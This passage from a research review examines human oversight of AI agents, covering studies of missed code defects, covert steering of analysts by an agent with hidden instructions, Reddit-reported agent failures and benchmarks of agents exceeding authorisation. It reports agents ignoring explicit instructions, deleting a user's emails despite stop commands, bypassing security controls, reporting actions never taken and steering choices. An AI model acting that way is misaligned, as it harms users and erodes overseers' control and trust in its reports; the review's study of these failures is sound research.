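| The participant relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
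| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few people relied on the automatic check alone. More often, they also did something that felt like checking but couldn't have revealed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for, which left the review to the agent as well. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and the automatic check had both passed. Logs that only count how often people run tests or open files would therefore overstate how well they supervise.

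Participants were usually confident in their work even when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their results after the first round didn't noticeably improve this. In the second round, their confidence averaged 3.94 when they had missed the defect and 4.22 when they had fixed it. People who recheck code only when they feel unsure will therefore usually not recheck the code where they missed a defect.

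Users' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had caught a defect. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because some people rate themselves higher than others.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes of review would have caught the remaining defects. However, people who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which would make sense if they were reading and thinking about the code. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably show whether someone was reviewing well.

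Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI agents weren't detectably better at reviewing the results. The groups of beginners and advanced programmers were very small, and participants rated their own skill, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the pattern is plausible, because a reviewer has to think of what might be wrong before they can test for it.

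A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. If the effect is real, a single success was enough to restore their trust. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the defects varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the researchers still call it suggestive. Across all silent defects, people caught about the same share before and after seeing a visible failure.

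Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but their checks fitted the task better and they interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion. The first-round results showed participants that code could pass the automatic check and still be wrong, which is feedback that users of real agents often don't get. One participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap and checked more carefully from then on.

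The overall catch rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose and on unusual test conditions. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three, far more often than users would tolerate from a real product. Since people monitor reliable systems less well, programmers at work might catch a smaller share of defects. But the tasks were also short, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious. The participants also knew the code less well than programmers know a project they have worked on for years.

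### When the AI gets worse

Supervisors may also have to notice when an AI has become less reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants. The paper describes them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The AI only gave advice, so it wasn't an agent, but the participants had the same problem as someone supervising an agent whose work has begun to deteriorate.

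Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each heartbeat with a picture of a different recording, as a sign that something was badly wrong.

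Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since following every recommendation in the last block would have given them 0%, but guessing at random between the two possible answers would have given them about 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

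The experiment also tested whether having people form their own view before they see the AI's prevents automation bias, as is commonly proposed. Half the participants, chosen at random, classified each recording on their own, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues expected the first group to be better at rejecting bad advice, but it wasn't. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, the first group got 52% right and the second group got 65%.

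The first group recorded two answers for each heartbeat, one before seeing the AI's recommendation and one after. The accuracy of their initial answers stayed roughly the same throughout the experiment, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. As the system got worse, their final answers became less accurate than their initial ones, which means they were giving up correct answers in favour of wrong advice. They also became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers hadn't become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who had heard about the 96% accuracy may have doubted themselves instead of the AI.

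The result seriously undermines the idea that forming a view first is enough to protect people from bad advice, but it doesn't show that the practice is generally harmful. Each group had only 24 people, and the difference in the last block may partly reflect the mismatched pictures, which appeared only there. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The researchers collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024, when people had less experience with AI, although the age of the technology matters less because the recommendations were scripted. A real malfunction would probably be harder to notice than a system that gets everything wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting such failures, because they can monitor results across many patients, while a physician sees only a few cases at a time and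 is often in a hurry.

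## Who makes the judgement calls inside a delegated task?

The programmers and physicians in those experiments were looking for errors, and every task had a right answer. Many of the choices an agent makes while it works have no right answer, so a user can check the result, find no errors, and still end up with something they wouldn't have chosen.

### What the request leaves out

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher planning a class trip to an aquarium. The teacher asks an agent what tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults, including the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, sees that the price it found matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the entrance the teacher has to pay a surcharge, because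 the agent had bought tickets at the residents' price, assuming that all the children lived in the state.

This teacher wasn't complacent, but they could only check what the agent had done, and it hadn't occurred to them that residence affected the price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the agent's answer task-valid, because it satisfied the request as written, but not user-valid, because it didn't fit the user's circumstances. Even an agent that read every website correctly could buy the wrong tickets, because the request didn't include where the children lived.

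A better agent might notice that the price depends on residence and ask. But it can't ask about everything, and software that learns a person's preferences will always lack some context. Occasional wrong guesses also add up. Suppose a task contains 20 choices that matter to the user, and the agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. If the guesses are independent, all 20 will suit the user in only 36% of tasks. At 99% per choice, the figure is 82%.

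The children's residence is a fact that the teacher could have supplied in a second. Judgement calls are harder to hand back to users, who may not have an opinion until they see what depends on it. Statisticians call this problem in their own work the "garden of forking paths". An analyst makes a series of defensible choices about the data, and different choices can lead to very different results. In an experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 48 people analyses by an AI and asked what they would try next. The participants rarely suggested a specific alternative to the AI's choices, and they relied less on an extreme result if they had also seen analyses that made different choices.

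### A coin flip behind the advice

One might expect experts to do better, because they know the alternatives. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what effect something had. They worked with Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model.

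The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the task in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). A fictional farming cooperative offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and about 40% of them had enrolled. Its board wanted to know whether to subsidise a wider rollout or discontinue the service, and set the threshold at a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. The board didn't define productivity. Participants had to make four choices to produce an estimate, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the threshold.

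For each participant and each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The researchers call this the agent's lean. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the strongest case the data allowed. The agent was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against the lean. Participants didn't know about any of this.

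| Choice | One option | The other option | Participants who went with the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms' levels directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Whose gain to estimate | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |
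| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By how much each produces | 90% |

Overall, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, someone who ignored it would still have matched it half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore also compared how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This is consistent with the first figure, because if the agent's preference determined 72% of the choices and the remaining 28% matched it half the time by chance, the total would be 72 + 14, or 86%.

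Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing their hypotheses or methods after seeing the data. The late registration is a reason for caution about the trial's borderline results, but it can't explain a 72-point effect when a coin flip assigned the leans.

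### People who already had a view

In 77% of decisions, according to Cornelißen, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many participants may have had no opinion for the agent to overturn.

In 38 cases, however, participants had already expressed a preference. They switched 60% of the time if the agent then disagreed with them and 6% of the time if it agreed, an estimated effect of 53 percentage points. In a case described by Tamkin and reported by 新智元, an analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then gave the plan to Claude Code to carry out. The agent wrote the code but argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst agreed to use its recommendation.

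The coin flip decided whether the agent agreed, so the comparison between the 60% and the 6% is fair, but with only 38 cases the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Having a view may have offered some protection, because the 53-point gap is smaller than the 72-point gap across all decisions. But the people who spoke up first may already have been more experienced or more stubborn. The physicians who classified heartbeats before seeing an AI's advice also gave up correct answers, so writing down an opinion in advance looks like a weak safeguard when the AI then argues against it.

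IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, such as one between junior and senior analysts. Nearly a third of participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, and all of them knew the methods but were new to farming. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

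### From four small choices to one recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent leaned for or against recommending a rollout. When it leaned for, 54% of participants recommended one, compared with 36% when it leaned against. The estimated effect was 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. The trial also tested whether the lean could get people to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and even less certain (p = 0.110).

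Participants had little control over the recommendation. By that stage there wasn't much left to judge, because they already had an estimate and the board had told them the threshold it had to meet. In an exploratory analysis, the way the agent leaned on the four earlier choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

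Exploratory results deserve less weight than registered ones, but this one makes sense given how the task worked. Four choices with two options each produce 16 possible analyses, and the coin flips largely determined which one a participant ran. If a company has an agent do the analysis and a person sign off on the recommendation, the agent has made most of the decision before the person gets involved.

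### Did participants know how much they had deferred?

After the task, participants explained why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without access to their conversation with the agent. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73). Nobody suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

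The evidence doesn't establish that this was classic subconscious manipulation, as Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calls it in a quote published by 新智元. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people naturally give an argument that convinced them. They may leave out where it came from without having forgotten. Most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and nearly half did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so many probably would have acknowledged the agent's role if asked directly. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they merely went along with it.

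Which of these happened may not matter much to anyone who has to rely on the analysis. A manager reading the written reasons will see a competent analyst's case for yield per hectare, with no sign that the analyst would have argued just as fluently for the other measure if a coin had landed differently. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries that an analysis can look sound while resting on choices its author barely considered, and concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

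### Is it wrong to defer?

Listening to the agent didn't necessarily make the participants' work worse, because both options were defensible and there was no error to catch. Following a good argument isn't complacency either. An analyst who knows little about farming and hears a sensible reason to weight farms by production may do well to accept it, just as they might from a colleague. Participants also had no reason to think the agent's preference was arbitrary. In ordinary use, an agent's preference isn't random and may reflect a good deal of knowledge about statistical methods.

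However, the trial does show that finding the agent's argument convincing was a poor guide to which option was better. Participants mostly accepted the case for whichever option the coin favoured. The agent influenced them without deception, by "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Even when the argument for one option is strong, people need to hear the argument for the other before they can compare the two.

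The board was also better placed than the analyst or the agent to choose the measure of productivity. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost measure different things, and which of them counts as productivity depends on what the cooperative wants from its farms. An analyst working alone could have picked one without telling the board, so AI didn't create this problem. But an analyst who struggles with the choice is more likely to realise that they should mention it, whereas one who accepts a ready-made answer may never notice that the board had anything to decide.

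The same readiness to be persuaded is harmful when an adviser has a bad aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. At least three quarters of participants still described these advisers as helpful. The advisers did not carry out decisions as agents do, but the result suggests that users' satisfaction is weak evidence that an AI has served their interests.

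### When every team uses the same model

A single analyst who defers to an agent on a close call probably loses little, but the risk is greater when hundreds of analysts defer to the same agent. Cornelißen reports that when the agent had no assigned lean, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Real agents don't have hidden instructions to favour yield per hectare, but they may well favour certain options anyway, and those options will be the same for everyone who uses that model.

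Suppose ten teams study a question on which experts working independently would split evenly between two options. At least eight teams will agree only about 11% of the time, so a reader who sees that much agreement has some reason to think the evidence favours one side. Now suppose all ten teams use agents with the same lean and follow it 86% of the time, as in the trial. At least eight will then agree about 85% of the time, and the reader will mistake the agents' shared lean for a strong consensus among the teams. The real effect may be smaller, because the trial's agents were instructed to argue for their favoured option, and agents without that instruction might be less persuasive.

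IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers warn of this false consensus and think it could undermine the independence of AI safety reviews. That would be awkward because reviewers might be using a model to help judge whether that same model is safe. Anthropic raised a broader concern when it published an early 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, writing that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape how people understand the economy and society. Anthropic presents this as a possibility, and the survey itself asked about researchers' use of AI and their expectations.

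Human researchers aren't neutral in making these choices either. In an earlier project, many teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their estimates varied with their members' views on immigration. Teams opposed to immigration tended to measure the number of immigrants already in a country, use a narrower set of countries and rely on a single survey question. Teams in favour tended to measure the flow of new arrivals and include more countries. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two AI coding agents a stated belief against immigration and had them analyse the same question. Their average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

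Agents may therefore be less prone than people to skew an analysis towards their politics, at least when the belief comes from a prompt. That is an advantage for any single study. But the disagreement between the human teams was also useful, because it showed readers how much the answer depended on choices that the data couldn't settle. If most teams adopted one agent's preferred analysis, the result would depend just as much on those choices, and far fewer people would notice.

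The two studies also suggest that the kind of instruction an agent gets matters. A general political belief hardly affected an agent's estimates, but in the farming trial, hidden instructions about specific choices determined what the agent argued for. The trial's participants never suspected that anyone had written such instructions. A company that supplies an agent to its staff or customers could write them too.

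### The participants who worked without AI

Doing a whole analysis without agents, to keep them away from judgement calls, could lead to many more serious errors and slower work. In the trial, reviewers who didn't know which analyses had involved AI found serious flaws in method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without it (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 by analysts who used Claude Code (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

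These numbers don't establish that Claude Code caused the improvement. According to 新智元, the 11 chose to work without AI. Random assignment, which makes the rest of the trial convincing, only determined the agent's leans. People who turn down an AI agent in 2026 may differ from those who accept one in coding skill, motivation or how they normally work. The group is also so small that 6 flawed analyses out of 11 are compatible, by a standard calculation, with an underlying rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Even the low end of that range is above the top of the other group's range, about 17%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and a difference between the people in the two groups is a much more serious possibility.

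Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, though the same trial produced the unflattering 86%. An agent quite plausibly prevents coding mistakes during an hour's work on unfamiliar data. But even if the agent caused the whole difference in quality, the analysts may not have had to accept its leans to get the benefit. Claude Code could have written equally sound code for yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, and left the analyst to choose between them.

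## What goes wrong when users hand over more authority than they meant to?

The analysts in the farming trial let an agent sway their choices, but the agent only carried out the analysis they had asked for. People who let an agent send email or delete files may also give it authority to do things they never wanted done.

### Principals and agents

In economists' principal-agent theory, a principal has an agent act for them, as shareholders do with managers. The principal can't see everything the agent knows or does, and can't write instructions that cover every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory to AI agents, with the user as principal.

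Some of what the user can't see exists before the task starts, such as an agent's tendency to email people unprompted. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) calls these hidden characteristics, and separates them from hidden actions, which happen during the work. Effort is one example. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that privately decides which AI model to run and how much computing to use. Suppose x units of computing, at $10 each, produce a result worth 100(1 − e^(−x)) dollars. The user would want the agent to continue until another unit adds only $10 of value, when the result is worth $90. If the agent pays for the computing but receives half the value, it does best to stop at $80. The user sees an $80 itinerary and doesn't know that it could have been better. (With a real AI agent, the money and the motive belong to the company that runs it.)

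Incomplete instructions cause trouble even when nobody has a motive to cut corners. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't ruled out any platform or sales tactic, or specified when the agent should ask for consent. Conventional software avoids this problem with permissions that either allow or block an action. Users limit an AI agent both through instructions that describe what they want it to do and through the accounts and permissions they connect, which determine what it can do. People over-delegate most easily when they rely on the instructions and leave the permissions broad.

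Principals traditionally protect themselves by paying for good results, monitoring the agent and penalising misconduct. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that monitoring is costly, and that even full access to an AI system's internal states wouldn't reliably reveal its intent. This responds to the objection that software can log everything it does, so users should be able to see far more than a shareholder can. A log can show whether an agent sent an email, but usually only after the email has gone out.

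### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using an AI classifier, they found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the work. These posts described 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories in seven groups.

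| Group | Share of failures | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Acts on work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Expresses too much certainty (3.6%) |
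| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | (single category: appears to succeed but misses the user's aim) |

The autonomy group relates most directly to authority. It includes acting outside the task, taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%), and bypassing security controls (1.3%). But an agent can also exceed its authority by ignoring an explicit instruction, if the instruction was to leave something alone.

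These shares of complaints don't measure how often each failure happens, because people tend to post about whatever annoyed or alarmed them, and two of the eight communities supplied more than half of the posts. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The ranking by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (ρ = 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings). For example, excessive flattery and apology made up only 1.3% of the complaints, but 13 of the 16 people who rated that category had experienced it. None of the 73 had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure.

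The survey may undercount severe failures. Participants rated the bypassing of security controls and the exposure of information as the most severe, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5, but only 5 of 17 reported experiencing the first and 1 of 14 the second. Participants also expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61 across the 23 categories), so some of them may have had information exposed without knowing it. The samples were also small, with only 14 to 17 people rating each category.

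Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31.4% of all failures to 20.7%, while the share involving stopping and resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating larger tasks. This is plausible, but because the shares add up to 100%, a fall in one group's share raises the combined share of the others even if those failures haven't become more common.

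### Regret after a successful task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use a person's files and email. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting, averaging 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts the work as competent but regrets that the agent acted without explicit authorisation.

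However, the task did include sending the email. One student acknowledged this ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written") but still wanted a safeguard that would make the agent wait for a review. The agent had stayed within its instructions, but the students found that those instructions gave it more authority than they liked. The email is therefore a case of over-delegation, although the students hadn't chosen to hand over that authority, because the researchers had written the task.

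The students also rated the email task as less successful than the others, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more, so some of their regret may have been about the email itself. They wanted much less oversight when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, which the researchers had designed as the task with the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before doing anything. Pochampally and colleagues think people object to actions that are irreversible and visible to others, but they can't confirm this because the two tasks differed in too many ways and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

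### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems act as people intend. It had worked well for her for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw was archiving old messages from some accounts when Yue asked it to look at another inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

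The second inbox was far larger. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the emails shared that window with Yue's instructions. When the window fills up, the agent compresses the earlier contents to make room, which is called compaction. According to Yue, compaction removed the instruction to wait, and OpenClaw went ahead with the clean-up.

Yue messaged OpenClaw from her phone twice, in different words, telling it to stop, but it continued. She had to run to the computer and shut down the processes by hand. By then, OpenClaw had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Commenters later told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop".

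Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success with a test inbox. That inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, in which case those weeks didn't test for this failure. Yue had also told OpenClaw only to read and suggest, while its account permissions gave it the authority to delete. Read-only access would have protected the emails whatever happened to the instruction.

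After the incident, OpenClaw saved a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. This is an improvement because the memory file survives compaction, but the agent can still delete email. Mittal and colleagues' participants also favoured changing what they tell the agent, and such changes made up 36% of their longer-term remedies. People who had experienced a failure were less likely to propose changing permissions than people who had only imagined one.

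The explanation of the cause is Yue's own reconstruction. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in OpenClaw's files, but said she might have missed something.

### How often do agents overstep?

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and built 286 test tasks from them. For each task, they specified the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. The agent could always take those actions but never needed them to complete the task. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent found the right fix, but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

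The researchers ran four AI models with three kinds of agent software, at low and high reasoning effort, 6,864 times in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The rate was about the same in runs where they completed the task (19.1%), so a finished task is no evidence that the agent stayed within its limits. Higher reasoning effort made no overall difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a convenient shortcut (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Defences against attackers therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

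Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They derived every task from a case in which an agent had overstepped, and each task included some pressure to do so again. Everyday requests may be much safer. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate of 19.5% for coding agents, but it also used scenarios designed to provoke this behaviour, so the two studies together don't establish one in five as a general rate. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions they had listed in advance and stopped each run after about five minutes. An agent that works for hours has more opportunities to overstep.

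### Do users over-delegate, or do agents over-reach?

The answer affects who should fix the problem and who should pay for the damage. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) discusses negligent selection, in which a user may be at fault for choosing an unsuitable agent. After Yue's incident, Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, warned of the opposite danger, "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Crawford wants audits that trace what went wrong and who was responsible.

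One way to separate the effect of the user's instructions from the effect of the agent is to vary each while keeping the other the same. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, with models that are now old. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and the agent deletes the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish.

In 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared requests that stated what the user consented to with otherwise identical requests that didn't. Removing the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 3.9% to 15.8% when it ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, and from 0% to 17.1% on GLM-4.6. Clear limits from the user can therefore make a big difference, but the researchers picked these scenarios by hand. In a broader set that also varied the wording, files and distractions, the effect on GLM-4.6 was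 only 2.6 percentage points.

The choice of agent software mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The users' requests were the same, so they can't explain the gap. Qu and colleagues had disabled the permission checks, so the 27.7% doesn't describe Claude Code with approval prompts on. Their automatic scoring also raised some false alarms, all in one type of scenario. Still, the 25-fold difference is strong evidence that developers can prevent much of the over-reach.

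An agent over-reaches if it does something its instructions didn't cover, even if its permissions allow it. Yue's case involved both over-delegation and over-reach. She gave OpenClaw the power to delete email when she only wanted it sorted, and it deleted email against her explicit instruction. The students' agent followed its instructions when it sent the email, but in another task it saved a schedule to the student's folder without saying so, which surprised 8 of the 20.

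### Trusting an agent one helped to make

Users might be able to avoid both problems by teaching an agent their preferences in detail. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this for home energy preferences with 12 people in the UK. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and had the description revised if they differed too much. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

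Fell then put new questions to the participants and their agents separately. Some agents matched their owners on nearly everything, and others on almost nothing. The agents gave strong opinions more often than their owners and never chose the neutral option, which owners sometimes did. One question was about a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner against. These owners worried about needing the car urgently, which the interviews hadn't covered.

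Participants couldn't notice this pattern, because each saw only their own agent, and mostly on questions where they had been able to correct it. Some preferred the agent's answer and changed their minds. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The study had no comparison group of people who received a ready-made agent, so it can't show that taking part raised anyone's trust. People's opinions on unfamiliar subjects also shift, which would produce some mismatches even with a perfect agent. All the participants initially wanted an agent that acted only with explicit permission, but some could imagine giving it more independence once it had earned their trust. If they judged it by answers they had already corrected, they would give it that independence too soon.

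### Asking too often and delegating too little

Agents can also ask for permission they don't need. This accounted for 81 of the 6,623 failures on Reddit, or 1.2%, and Mittal and colleagues' survey participants rated its severity 1.9 out of 5, among the lowest ratings. The small Reddit share doesn't mean the problem is rare, and a severity rating for one needless question doesn't measure the burden of fifty.

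Asking the user seems to reduce over-reach. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. OpenHands completed slightly more of Qu and colleagues' tasks than the less cautious agents did, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. But the user in Zhang and colleagues' tests was an AI model that always had access to the limits, answered every question and had instructions to refuse any action that exceeded them. Real people approve most requests, often by reflex, so asking would probably protect them less.

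Users can also be too cautious. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to delegate, with a 1% chance that the agent oversteps and causes 10 hours of trouble. The expected loss is 6 minutes, so delegating saves 19 minutes on average. Someone who believes the risk is 5% will expect to lose 30 minutes, so they will do the job by hand and won't find out that their estimate was wrong.

Mittal and colleagues found that participants who considered a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it 0.6 points more severe, on a five-point scale, than those who had. They were also about 0.9 points less willing to delegate again. Perhaps people learn from experience that most failures are manageable. But the study recruited only people who use agents often, so it excluded anyone who had given up on them after a serious failure.

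Wanting control isn't necessarily a mistake either. Of the 64 students who answered Pochampally and colleagues' screening survey, only 6% preferred full delegation and 5% full manual control. The 20 who then used OpenClaw mostly agreed that it could save time on realistic student tasks (4.30 out of 5), yet 9 of them would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. Any of the nine who wouldn't let it search a folder for a payment deadline would probably lose time for little benefit, but reviewing an email to a professor before the agent sends it takes only the minute needed to read the draft.

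## When does a human reviewer improve on the AI alone?

A student who reads an agent's email before it goes out may correct a mistake or replace a correct date with a wrong one. Whether review improves the work overall depends on how often each happens and how good the work was to begin with.

### Catches and spoils

Let a be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are right, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the reviewer's spoil rate. The reviewer leaves most of the right outputs alone and fixes some of the wrong ones, so accuracy after review is

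a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more outputs than they spoil, so (1 − a)d has to be larger than a·f. That is the same as

a < d/(d + f)

Suppose a reviewer fixes 40% of the AI's wrong outputs and spoils 5% of its correct ones. The 40% is about the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If the AI gets 70 outputs in 100 right, the reviewer fixes 12 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 3.5 of the correct ones, which raises accuracy to 78.5%. If the AI gets 95 right, the same reviewer fixes 2 and spoils 4.75, and accuracy falls to about 92%. At these rates, the reviewer improves accuracy only when the AI alone is right less than about 89% of the time (0.4/0.45).

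The better the AI, the more right outputs there are to spoil for each error the reviewer might catch.

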